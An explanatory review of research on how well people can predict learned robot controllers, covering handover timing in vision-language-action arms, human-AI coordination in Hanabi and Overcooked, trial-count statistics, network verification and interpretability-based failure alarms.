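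However, participants rated their agreement with the statement that they were confident the robot would be able to do the task, rather than making a yes-or-no prediction. The researchers counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as predictions of success, and everything else, including "neutral", as predictions of failure. Somebody who saw a 70% success rate and chose "neutral" because three failures in ten seemed like a lot would be counted as predicting failure, and would usually be marked wrong.

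This could account for much of the poor score. A person who understood every number but was confident only at rates of 80% or more would score 67%. Someone confident only about wiping the cutting board, the one task the robot never failed, would score 40%. If one person in six were that cautious and the rest were confident only at 80% or more, the average score would be about 62%. The observed 61.9% is therefore weak evidence that people misunderstand success rates, and no evidence that the rates made them good at predicting the robot.

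In other respects, people used the rates sensibly. The higher the rate, the more comfortable they were with the robot doing the task in their home and the more they trusted it to work alone. But some may have expected too much, because when people were most confident that the robot would succeed, the average estimate they had seen was only about 76%. The researchers could have tested this directly by asking people for a percentage and checking whether tasks rated at 70% succeeded about 70% of the time.

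For these 16 tasks, the robot's success rate on a similar task was a poor guide to whether it would succeed. Someone who relied on that rate alone would have been right 49% of the time, well below the score for always saying "success". For example, the policy for wiping the board always succeeded, but the similar task was making toast, at which the robot succeeded only 20% of the time. Yet in the final questionnaire, 84% of participants called the real success rate on a similar task useful, more than for any other kind of information.

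Three members of the laboratory paired the tasks by the skills each seemed to need, and some pairs involved different robots, so a better way of matching tasks might help. Some of the success rates came from only five attempts, so one more success would have raised the rate by 20 percentage points. Nineteen participants said that a similar task's results were useful only to the extent that the tasks were alike, and one of them reported preferring a gut feeling to a poor match.

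Descriptions of failures did not significantly improve predictions of success, but they may help people avoid harm when the robot fails, which the study did not score. If the woman knows that the arm tends to drop chair legs, she can keep her foot out of the way even if she is no better at guessing whether it will drop this one. Participants in both of the researchers' studies wanted to know about consequences of this kind. In the other study, 14 people in a university lobby watched a real arm, trained by imitation, put soup cans on a shelf. They did not predict its movements either, but one worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor, and others asked how fast the robot worked and how much space it needed.

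### Outcome, next action and path

A 62% score for predicting whether a robot will succeed measures something different from a 62% score for choosing which path it will take. An *outcome* prediction is about whether the robot will complete the task. A *next-action* prediction is about what it will do now, such as which leg it will take or whether it will let go. A *path* prediction is about where the arm will travel.

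| Kind of prediction | Question to the person | Robots that people have predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Will it succeed? | Learned policies on 16 real tasks (Sheidlower and colleagues) |
| Next action | Which way will it move next? | A virtual robot with a simple strategy (Brooks and Szafir) |
| Path | Which of these three movements did you expect? | Arms driven by written planners (Dragan and Srinivasa; Horter and colleagues) |

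Brooks and Szafir used their next-action question only as an entry check. They had already told participants the virtual robot's strategy, and anyone who answered wrongly reread the description and tried again until they got it right. The whole-route tests with Fisac and colleagues' robots come closer to measuring how well people predict a series of actions, but those robots also followed planners.

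Being good at one kind of prediction doesn't make a person good at the others. The woman may know that the arm delivers the right leg nine times in ten but not whether it will pass in front of her or behind her. She could also know its path and be unable to tell whether its grip will hold. When the camera was moved, π0.5 and VLANeXt succeeded about equally often, so she could not have predicted from their success rates which of them would fumble.

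Hardly anyone has tested whether people can predict the next action or path of current vision-language-action models, although someone whose hands are near the gripper needs to predict both. Research on predicting outcomes is slightly further along, but the policies in Sheidlower and colleagues' tasks date from 2024. In other experiments, people predict what a policy will do after receiving an explanation of it, mainly so that researchers can compare explanations.

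A path test for a VLA would also need different scoring. Dragan and Srinivasa could mark one video as correct because their planner always produced the same movement. But suppose a learned policy moves the arm behind an obstacle in seven runs out of ten and in front of it in the other three. Someone who knows these odds and always answers "behind" will be right 70% of the time, and so will someone who thinks the arm never goes in front. To tell them apart, researchers would have to record many runs from the same starting scene and ask people how likely each movement is. The difference would matter when working beside the arm, because only the person who knows the odds would keep her hands clear of both routes.

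## What goes wrong when the partner is a learned policy?

Shared work can fail because a person wrongly predicts the robot, for instance by expecting its arm to pass behind her when it passes in front. It can also fail because the policy responds wrongly to her, for instance by handing her a screwdriver while both her hands are busy. To tell which problem it is, one can ask whether she could do the job well if she knew the policy perfectly. If she could, her predictions were the problem, and practice or explanations might help. If the arm would still get in her way, somebody has to change the policy.

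Few experiments have had people share physical work with a learned policy, so much of the evidence comes from games.

### Help that comes too early

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, trained the VLA π0.5 to help people with assembly. In one task, similar to the woman's, a person builds a miniature chair while an arm hands over bolts and screwdrivers. Nobody tells the arm what to do, so the policy has to infer from the camera images whether the person has started on the seat or the back, which need different bolts, and when the person is ready for the next part. For each task, the researchers recorded 100 demonstrations in which one person did the assembly and another steered the arm.

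π0.5 finished all the steps in 20 out of 20 attempts at the chair. A different policy, trained on the same demonstrations but without π0.5's earlier training on many robot tasks, got through half the work on average and chose wrongly about six times per chair, for example by grabbing the wrong screwdriver. Those were failures to read the person, and knowing about them would not have helped her much.

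Handovers also took more training than handling objects. On a longer task, assembling a radio, π0.5 made no manipulation errors after 20 demonstrations but needed up to 60 to hand things over reliably. The researchers suspect that its earlier training included no work with people. They ran each version only five times, so these numbers are rough.

Even with 100 demonstrations, the arm sometimes began to hand over a tool before the person had put out a hand. Xu and colleagues trace this to what they call *action leakage*. The policy outputs action chunks of 16 steps, and the training data has ten steps per second, so each chunk covers 1.6 seconds. Suppose the operator in one demonstration starts the handover 0.3 seconds after the person stretches out her hand. An image from 0.6 seconds before she does so shows her still at work, but the chunk that starts at that image contains nine steps of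 holding still and then seven of moving towards her. The network therefore learns to sometimes output the start of a handover when the image shows a busy person.

An image from just before a handover looks much like any other image of somebody working, so the network can't learn to produce such chunks only at the right time. If each wait in the demonstrations lasted 20 seconds, 12 of its 200 images (6%) would show a busy person but be paired with a chunk that includes movement. With 40-second waits, the share would fall to 3%. This fits the researchers' view that more waiting data makes false starts rarer but can't eliminate them.

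The execution horizon determines how much of a leaked movement the arm carries out. With a horizon of four, the arm in this example would hold still for four steps before the policy received a new observation. With a horizon of 12, it would hold still for nine steps and then move towards the person for three. That small movement may bring the arm to a position where it never waited in the demonstrations. From there, the policy may go on to complete the handover, which the researchers call a *false commitment*.

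Engineers adopted action chunks partly to fix the opposite problem. A policy that chose one movement at a time could freeze, because each image of a pause led it to keep pausing. A chunk can include the movement that ends the pause. This works well when the robot is alone and the pause has a typical length, but here the length depends on the person.

The researchers reproduced the fault in simulation, with no person involved. They trained π0.5 to wait for a light before grabbing a block, then tested it with the light always off. The arm still sometimes reached for the block, so the fault doesn't depend on quirks of human behavior.

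### Making the arm wait

Retraining is one possible remedy, but Xu and colleagues left the network as it was and changed how the arm chooses among its outputs. They first found the places where the arm usually waited in the demonstrations, by looking for clusters of positions. While the arm is near one of these places, the policy generates 16 candidate chunks at once. Each gets a reward r between 0 and 1, which is high if the chunk ends close to the waiting place and doesn't drift away from it. As the candidates take shape out of noise, the method repeatedly resamples them so that their probabilities approach

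π_tilt(a | c) ∝ π(a | c) · exp(λ·r(a))

where c is what the robot observes and λ sets the strength of the preference. With λ = 2, the value in the experiments, a candidate with full reward counts about 7.4 times as much as one with none. If the policy had produced waiting and handing over equally often, waiting would now have a probability of 88%. The arm then carries out the candidate with the highest reward. A second step, the pull, shifts the commanded positions towards the waiting place, because many small movements could otherwise add up and carry the arm out of the area where the method works.

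In effect, the arm stays as long as any of the 16 candidates ends near the waiting place. When the person puts out her hand, the candidates should all lead away from the waiting place, so the rewards drop to zero and the policy acts as usual.

To test this, the researchers had the arm hold a tool for five minutes beside a person who sat with her hands on the table. They ran each condition eight times.

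| | Horizon 4 | Horizon 8 | Horizon 12 | Horizon 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False commitments per trial, original | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| False commitments per trial, steering and pull | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Distance the hand drifted, original | 1.04 m | 1.29 m | 2.20 m | 2.06 m |
| Distance the hand drifted, steering and pull | 0.49 m | 0.23 m | 0.24 m | 0.07 m |

The fix clearly works at a horizon of 16. At 12, drift drops sharply, but false commitments differ by only one or two events in 40 minutes. The test probably understates the problem, because the researchers noticed more false starts when the person moved, and anyone assembling a chair would move.

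### Sixteen people assemble a radio

Sixteen people, most of whom knew little about robots, then assembled the radio with the arm. In the demonstrations, the assembly took five and a half minutes on average and included ten handovers. Each person worked once with a horizon of 4 and no steering, and once with a horizon of 12 plus steering and the pull.

Everyone finished with both the longer and the shorter horizon, and nobody experienced a false commitment. With the longer horizon, people finished significantly sooner and the arm had fewer failures that required a reset. The arm also made more small mistakes, such as grasping a part twice, but recovered quickly. With the shorter horizon, it took longer to commit to helping.

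Eleven of the 16 participants preferred the longer horizon and called it smoother and faster, while the other five found the shorter one more accurate. That split could easily be due to chance, and questionnaire scores for workload, usability and fluency did not differ significantly between the two versions. Usability scores for both were in the lower half of the usual range, which the researchers think may be because the arm failed about once per assembly.

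The arm also bumped people's outstretched hands more often with the longer horizon, about eight times compared with once. Most of these were light touches, and nobody was hurt. The bumps tended to happen when people held their hands higher than the demonstrators had, or near the edge of the camera's view. The difference barely reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested many measures without correcting for multiple comparisons. Still, one would expect more bumps if the arm checks the hand's position less often.

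Because the study compared two remedies, it doesn't show how much harm premature handovers do. It also can't separate the effects of the horizon from those of steering. Participants had practised with an arm that an experimenter was steering by hand, secretly or openly, so they may have expected a partner with human timing.

### Taking over part of the robot

Someone who has watched a robot do one job may want to use the same skill for another. In *Imagining In-distribution States*, Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues (2024) give the example of Sally, whose robot arm often carries cups of tea for her. To water her flowers, she has the arm carry a cup of water over the flower bed and turns its wrist herself so that the water pours out on the way. She controls only the wrist and leaves the rest to the policy, which the researchers call *partitioned control*.

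Sally expects the arm to keep moving along the bed. The policy was trained with reinforcement learning, which penalised it for spilling and for every moment before the cup arrived. The finished policy keeps the cup level, so Sally has never seen what it does with a tipped one. Training may have had little effect on that behaviour, or it may have taught the policy a reaction to spills that she doesn't know about.

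In a simulation, researchers trained two policies to reach a goal inside a workspace, then had a simulated user steer them sideways out of it. One policy moved erratically outside the workspace and reached both of the user's goals only half the time. The other had learned to stop moving forward until it was back inside, which blocked the user's plan. This behaviour was orderly, but someone who had watched only the policy's successes could not have foreseen it.

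The proposed remedy is to give the policy a false picture of its situation. A detector checks whether the current state s is unlike anything in D, the states from runs like those the user has watched. If so, the method picks the most similar state in D,

s′ = argmin d(s, s′), over all s′ in D

where d is the distance between two states, and the robot does what the policy would do in s′. If the cup is 40 cm along the bed and tipped by 70 degrees, the closest familiar state might be a nearly level cup at 40 cm. The arm then carries on along the bed while Sally pours.

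This assumes that people expect a robot in a new situation to do what it did in the most similar one they have seen. The researchers acknowledge that a simple distance between states may not match what a person considers similar. The method also hides the spill from the policy, so if the cup tipped by accident, the arm would presumably carry on and spill the rest.

Eighteen people tried the watering task with a real arm and a cup of beads. They first watched the arm carry cups to three places. Then they had a minute to pour the beads evenly into five containers, once with the original policy, once with a version that stopped whenever beads were spilling, and once with the remedy. The error for each attempt was the total number of grams by which containers fell short of 68 grams each. Containers holding 68, 68, 50, 30 and 80 grams would give an error of 18 + 38 = 56 grams.

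People said that the remedy matched their expectations best and the original policy least. They poured far more evenly with the remedy than with the original policy, and slightly more evenly than with the stopping version. With the original policy, the arm tended to move away from them once they turned the wrist. Five of the 18 learned to use this movement by waiting until the cup had almost reached the end of the bed before tipping it, so that the arm moved back across the flowers as it poured. Most of them needed nearly the whole minute to work this out, but their success suggests that much of the trouble came from people predicting the arm's movement wrongly, and that practice would have reduced it.

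Across the study, people whose expectations the robot met tended to pour more evenly, a correlation that Sheidlower and colleagues call strong. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people rated the robot after they had finished, and those who had done well may have decided that it had behaved as expected, much as people did in the tea study. The remedy also kept the arm moving steadily along the bed, which would have helped anyone pour evenly, whatever they expected. A better test would compare people who used the same version of the robot but had written down different expectations beforehand.

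### Conventions that only the machine knows

Researchers have used games to study more closely how a skilled partner can still be hard to work with. In the card game Hanabi, players cooperate to build five piles of cards in order, for at most 25 points. They can see their partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited supply of hints, such as pointing out all the red cards in the partner's hand. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal meaning.

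Engineers often train agents for such games by *self-play*, in which an agent plays many games with copies of itself. Suppose one copy happens to hint at red cards, its partner then discards its oldest card, and the game goes well. Training reinforces both actions, until a hint about red means "discard your oldest card". Agents from another training run might use blue instead, or give red a different meaning. Either convention works for the agents that share it, but nobody else could guess it.

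*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects published scores that show the effect. The scores come from studies with different partners and conditions, so only the large differences mean much.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With other agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA (learned) | 22.7 | 1.0 | – |
| SAD (learned) | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
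| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (written rules) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

ACHA also played with agents from separate runs of the same training method, and *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that these pairs scored barely above zero. The rule-based agent had the lowest score in self-play, but it did better with people than a learned agent whose self-play score was nearly twice as high. For comparison, pairs of people on a Hanabi website average 17 points, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). That figure may be biased, because online players often abandon games they can no longer finish perfectly.

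Other-Play was designed to prevent private conventions. The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so a stranger has no reason to expect red to be special, and the agent was trained not to rely on such arbitrary choices. Siu and colleagues therefore expected people to do better with Other-Play than with SmartBot, the strongest rule-based agent. They had 29 people play three games with each agent, without telling them which was which.

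The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including how much they trusted and understood it. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that players found the learned agent unpredictable and unreliable, and disliked it even when the team scored well.

Participants may have preferred SmartBot because of its conventions, not because its rules were written by hand. Those conventions are common among human players, and many of the participants were experienced, so they might have liked a learned agent with the same conventions just as much. The result also doesn't show who misunderstood whom. The learned agent would seem unreliable if players misunderstood its hints or if it misunderstood theirs.

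The same group later ran a larger study with 241 people and eight agents, including newer learned agents whose training discourages all conventions. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, found that the team's final score again only weakly predicted which agents people liked. Better predictors included the variety of an agent's actions and how often it made plainly good moves or plainly bad ones, such as discarding a card known to be playable. The researchers conclude that training should also discourage moves that look irrational to people, even when those moves are rational.

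### Partners with only one way to work

Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, is closer to a workbench because both players move at once and can block each other. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Micah Carroll and colleagues trained agents by self-play and paired them with a model that imitated human players. The agents did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the model, they did much worse than agents trained to play with it. The pattern was the same with real people, though less strong. The agents trained with the model did better mostly because they adapted to what the person did.

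Training with people's habits in mind did not make these agents flexible. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a game with one of the publicly available agents from that work. The human player put an ingredient on the central counter for the agent to pick up, which would have saved both of them a lot of walking. The agent froze for about 80% of the rest of the game, and the team scored nothing. When the player gave up on the counter and walked around the kitchen as the agent did, the team scored 40. By then the player could predict the agent well enough, but the agent had no useful response to the better plan.

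*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes another case, in a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make. An agent that had trained only with partners that made onion soup spoiled the tomato soup of a person who preferred tomatoes. The person's preference was reasonable, even though it lowered the score somewhat.

Training with a wider range of partners helps. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), people in one kitchen scored higher with an agent that had learned several conventions than with an expert human partner, though the difference was only just significant. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners, and reports better scores than earlier methods with simulated human players in all five standard kitchens. But variety has limits,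 and Paleja and colleagues suspect that one popular method teaches agents to work alone because about a third of their training partners act at random and are no help.

### Reading and editing the partner

If private conventions are the problem, letting people see the policy might help. Paleja and colleagues tested this with 50 people in two Overcooked kitchens. They trained agents whose policies were small decision trees that chose among whole steps such as "get an onion". After the researchers removed redundant branches, the trees had only two or three leaves, so an ordinary person could easily read them.

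They divided the participants into five groups of ten. One group could view and edit the tree between games. Another saw a tree that the computer had retrained on their recent play. A third could view a fixed tree, and a fourth played with the same tree without seeing it. The fifth played with a neural network that they could not inspect. Everyone played four games in each kitchen.

People who could see the tree did not do measurably better than people who couldn't. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree scored higher than those who could only look at it, and they improved from game to game. Participants who already knew about decision trees improved more. Ratings of the editing screen varied widely.

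In the kitchen where the players had to pass each other ingredients, the neural network beat every version of the tree. In the other kitchen it beat every version except the editable one, where the difference was not significant. But the network was also stronger with simulated partners, scoring 403 and 295 in the two kitchens compared with 315 and 171 for the trees, so the study compares a strong opaque partner with weaker readable ones.

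This may also explain why reading the tree did not help. Seeing that her partner will never bring her a tomato tells a person what to expect, but it doesn't get her the tomato, whereas editing the tree lets her change what the partner does. With ten people per group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. And because each leaf of the tree gave probabilities, even a careful reader could not have predicted every step.

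None of the groups came close to the score of a simple programmed strategy in the kitchen where cooperation was optional. Two programmed cooks that shared ingredients scored 408 there, and two that worked separately scored 306.

### How far the games carry over to robots

The games leave out much of what makes a robot arm hard to work with. Hanabi players take turns, so an agent can't act too early the way the arm did with the screwdriver. Paleja and colleagues made both cooks move in step so that the computer's speed would not decide the score, and their agents chose whole tasks while a separate planner worked out the route. Players also lose only points when they misjudge a partner, while the arm could scrape the woman's skin. The results therefore apply to predicting what a partner will do next, and hardly at all to predicting its path or timing.

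Robots also learn differently. Few people would train an arm to assemble chairs by having it practise only with a copy of itself. Xu and colleagues' arm learned from a person who was helping another person, so its habits came from human cooperation and should be easier to predict than conventions developed between two copies of a policy. But it learned from only a few demonstrators, and the bumped hands show how narrow their habits can be. A worker who holds out her hand a little higher than they did puts the policy in a situation somewhat unlike those it was trained on.

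The most useful lesson from the games is probably that good test scores don't guarantee a good partner. An agent's score with familiar partners was a poor guide to how it would do with new ones, and the team's score was a poor guide to whether people wanted to work with the agent again. Both could easily be true of robots. The radio study hints that people's preferences may be different with robots, since most chose the faster arm despite its extra mistakes, but it compared two versions of one learned policy. Nobody has yet repeated the Hanabi comparison at a workbench, with a learned arm and a programmed one that finish the job equally well.

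## What does it cost to find out what a learned controller will do?

Before a company puts a robot arm with a learned controller beside a worker, someone could try to find out what the arm will do by watching it work, calculating its behaviour from the policy, or looking inside the network. Watching takes many trials, and the worker has to do any that the company skips. The other two methods require access to the network, and usually specialists and a lot of computing.

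### Counting failures

Suppose the arm has a fixed chance p of dropping a leg at each handover, and one handover doesn't affect the next. The chance of n handovers without a drop is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that still fits a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the arm dropped legs more often than that, it would complete n trials without a drop less than one time in twenty. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the drop rate is below about 3/n.

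| Handovers without a drop | Highest plausible drop rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Xu and colleagues' arm finished all 20 chairs, which is still compatible with failing on one chair in seven. The rule also applies to behavior that isn't a failure. If the arm has passed behind the woman 20 times in a row, it may still pass in front of her up to 14% of the time.

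If she builds 20 four-legged chairs a day, she sees 80 handovers of legs. She would need nearly eight weeks without a drop before she could conclude that the drop rate is below one in a thousand. A single drop in that time would raise the number of handovers she needs from 3,000 to about 4,700, and she would have to start again if an engineer retrained the policy.

Her count would also apply only to the conditions she worked in. Fei and colleagues varied seven aspects of a scene, such as the lighting and the camera position. If each aspect is either normal or changed, there are 128 combinations, and 300 clean trials of each would come to 38,400. Researchers can run that many in simulation. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports more than 420,000 attempts, nearly all simulated. But the standard simulated tasks don't include a co-worker, so they can't show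 how often the arm would surprise her.

### Telling two policies apart

Comparing two policies can take far more trials than checking one. Suppose one driving policy crashes once every 700 steps on average and another once every 640, as a pair of policies did in research on policy summaries. Their crash rates per step are p₁ = 0.00143 and p₂ = 0.00156. The number of steps each must drive before a crash count can tell them apart is

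n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The bracket comes to 0.00299 and the squared difference to 0.0000000179, so n is about 1.3 million steps for each policy. Each would crash roughly 1,900 to 2,000 times over that many steps. At ten steps per second, the test takes 36 hours of driving per policy, which is easy to run in simulation but not feasible on a road.

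Larger differences take far fewer steps to detect. If the second policy crashed once every 350 steps, about 16,000 steps of each policy would be enough. A crash count also leaves out nearly everything an observer could notice, such as how close a car drives to others, so someone watching might tell the policies apart much sooner than someone counting crashes.

### Why the policy does not give the future

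An engineer who has the whole policy might hope to skip the trials and calculate what the arm will do. For the present situation they can, because π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in it. For later moments they can't, as Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) explain in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, because they don't know what situation the arm will be in. If the arm takes action a₁ in state s₁, the probability of its next action is

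P(a₂ | s₁, a₁) = Σ P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂)

summed over every state s₂ that might follow. The policy supplies only the second factor. Suppose the arm fits a leg to the chair with probability 0.95 if the leg stays in the gripper, and 0.1 if it slips. If the leg stays put nine times in ten, the arm will fit it with probability 0.865. If it stays put only half the time, the probability is 0.525. The weights don't contain the friction of this particular leg or what the woman is about to do with it. Reading the current action chunk helps only for a moment, because the next one depends on an image that the camera hasn't taken yet.

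Chung and colleagues tested two ways to predict further ahead, using software agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can't pull a stuck box back. They trained separate neural networks to predict an agent's next five moves, and counted a prediction as right only if all five moves were right.

One method predicted an agent's coming moves using the calculations behind its current move. The agent, MuZero, plans by trying out many continuations in a *world model*, a learned simulation of the game. With only the board and the current move, the predictor was right 40% of the time. When it also received the continuation that MuZero had explored most, it was right 87% of the time. If mistakes on each move were independent, accuracy per move would have risen from 83% to 97%. MuZero plans again after every move, so it doesn't always follow its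 earlier plan.

Two other agents had no explicit plan, so the predictors received *activations*, the intermediate numbers a network computes. These improved the predictions only moderately. Chung and colleagues couldn't tell whether the activations contained something like a plan or were easier to learn from than the board.

The other method was to run these two agents in a world model and see what they did. This worked even better than reading MuZero's plans, because the world model was almost perfect. The researchers then made the world models less accurate, for instance by using a smaller network or by randomly cancelling a quarter of the agents' moves in the real game. Simulation-based predictions of moves generally lost more accuracy than plan-based ones.

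The computing was affordable for a company. Training an agent took one to seven days on one high-end graphics processor (GPU), and training its predictors about two more. A good enough world model would be much harder to get for the chair. It would have to predict camera images, which Chung and colleagues doubt is workable for a car on a real road. It would also have to predict the woman, who is trying to predict the arm. Most current VLAs have no plan like MuZero's to read, and many generate their actions from random noise, while the Sokoban agents always took their most probable action. Even at 87%, the predictor was another network, and nobody tested whether a person could use the plans.

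### Proving that something never happens

An engineer may not need a full forecast if they can prove that the arm will never do some particular thing. No number of trials can prove this, but the thirteen-number conveyor network is small enough to prove it by calculation. Each of its three intermediate numbers is either zero or positive, so there are at most eight patterns. Within each pattern, the score changes along a straight line as the part moves, so the engineer only has to check the ends of each line. With the feed off, the highest score is −0.84, at x = 0.4, so the arm never inspects at any position the sensor covers.

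But the number of possible patterns doubles with every such unit, so 300 units allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking properties of networks built from these units is NP-complete. A computer can therefore check a proposed counterexample quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

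*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared networks with decision trees on questions a person might ask about a single decision. The models' inputs were all yes-or-no values.

| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| How few inputs would have to change to alter it? | Quick | NP-complete |
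| Do these inputs guarantee it, whatever the others are? | Quick | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Quick" means computing time grows moderately with the size of the tree. For the first question, a computer can check every leaf that gives a different decision and count the inputs that would have to change to reach it. With 1,024 leaves and ten tests on the way to each, that takes at most about 10,000 comparisons. A coNP-complete question is about as hard as proving that no counterexample exists, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are probably harder. So trees have an advantage on all three questions, but the last one can be hard even for a tree.

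These worst-case results show that no known method is fast for every network, but checking a particular network may still be feasible. Katz and colleagues themselves proved several properties of networks with 300 units, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. The results also concern exact answers, and an approximate answer may take much less computation. They don't measure how well a person can predict a robot. A computer can quickly answer questions about a tree too large for anyone to read, and a worker may learn how an arm usually moves even if nobody can verify its network.

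For a robot arm that works from camera images, stating what to prove may be harder than proving it. A proof that the gripper never closes on a hand would need a condition on 150,528 pixel values that picks out exactly the images with a hand in the gripper, and nobody knows how to write one.

### Looking for concepts inside the network

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for recognisable concepts in a network's activations, rather than proving things about the whole network. One tool is a *probe*, a simple formula trained to read some fact from the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which probes recovered facts such as object positions from OpenVLA with more than 90% accuracy at most layers.

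However, information in a network doesn't always affect what the robot does. Grant and colleagues used probes to identify which kind of instruction a VLA had received, with more than 99% accuracy for all five VLAs they studied. Yet when they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

Instructions mattered most when the scene left the task unclear. On tasks where the visible objects largely indicated the goal, π0.5 succeeded in 32% of attempts without any instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT in 96%. Where the same scene allowed several goals, their success rates without instructions were only 6% and 12%. So if the parts on a worker's bench suggest one obvious job, the arm may well start on it whatever she asks for.

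Single activations rarely mean anything, because a network spreads each quantity over many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one thing a person could name. Swann and colleagues found that most features in the VLAs they studied matched memorised stretches of particular demonstrations. Some were more general, such as features active during grasping in many tasks. Fine-tuning on a small set of robot demonstrations made memorisation more common, and training on larger, more varied data produced more general features.

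In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) argue that this result depends on the method. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations for all the parts of an image, instruction and action before looking for features. Ahmed and colleagues kept the parts separate, and found many features whose names still fitted in attempts they had not used to choose the names.

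Grant and colleagues' results give this some support. When they replaced π0.5's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the robot succeeded in 81% of attempts if the autoencoder treated each part of the action separately, but in only 3% if it averaged the parts. For a smaller model, SmolVLA, averaging made almost no difference. So averaging can destroy information that π0.5 needs, but the results don't show how many of its features are general.

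### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a feature affects the robot's movement by *steering*, which means holding the feature at a high value while the robot runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) showed that steering with internal directions linked to how fast and which way the robot moves could change a VLA's behaviour without retraining. The published version reports tests in simulation and on a real arm.

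Ahmed and colleagues steered features that they had named after directions of movement. In OpenVLA, the arm moved in the named direction for 12 of the 14 movements they tried. In π0.5, it moved the opposite way. One feature normally accompanied movement in its named direction, but raising it cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Knowing which movement a feature accompanies may therefore not be enough to predict what raising it will do.

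Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task. Then, while the robot was looking at a different scene, they copied those activations into the part of the network that generates movements. In simulation, the robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of cases where its movement clearly resembled one task more than the other. A real arm did the recorded task in all 26 attempts for one pair of tasks, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks swapped roles. It never did so in 49 attempts without the copied activations.

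They then moved the object by 10 to 15 cm. With the copied activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts and closed on nothing, or on the wrong block if one was there. Grant and colleagues conclude that the network stores movements as paths to fixed positions, which would help explain why VLAs fail when somebody moves an object. But the copied activations came from images of the object in its old place, so it is not surprising that they sent the arm there. Without them, the arm went to the object's new position. The experiment is good evidence that the late layers of π0.5 contain positions and don't check them against the scene, but weaker evidence about how the arm behaves when nobody alters its activations. The effect was also much smaller in some other models, at 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T N1.5.

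### What reaches the person at the bench

Research of this kind can take a lot of computing and storage. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders, stored over 7.1 terabytes of data and used about 10,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one processor running for almost 14 months. A study of a single policy would need much less. But *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that researchers can test a change to a VLA's activations only by running the robot, which is slower than reading a language model's answer.

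People also have to decide what the features mean. Swann and colleagues labelled a sample by hand to train an automatic classifier. Ahmed and colleagues chose their list of concepts in advance and needed a simulator, or joint sensors and object tracking on the real robot, to tell when each applied. Because the features belong to one set of weights, engineers would have to check at least some of them again after retraining. A company that buys a robot may not be able to do any of this, since some manufacturers don't release the weights. The method in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) requires access to them.

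The woman could not use a list of features while holding a screwdriver, but she might be able to use an alarm. Ahmed and colleagues built one from their named features. It compares the features' recent activity with their activity in successful attempts, and a language model writes a short note about what differed. For example, if the gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, the note can report that the network showed signs of an upcoming grip before showing any sign that the gripper was near the bowl.

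In simulation with π0.5, the alarm caught 99% of failures and went off in 3% of successful attempts. It typically came ten steps after the failure began. The notes were much less reliable. They named the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and for 3 of the 8 real-robot failures that the researchers could score. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which covered too few stages of the task. They checked the notes against labels of what had gone wrong and did not test whether a worker could act on them.

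An alarm can work without inspecting the network's internals. Agia developed monitors that detect inconsistent behaviour and a lack of progress on the task, without needing examples of failure for training. These could suit a buyer who has no specialists, although they would be less useful for finding out what went wrong inside the policy.

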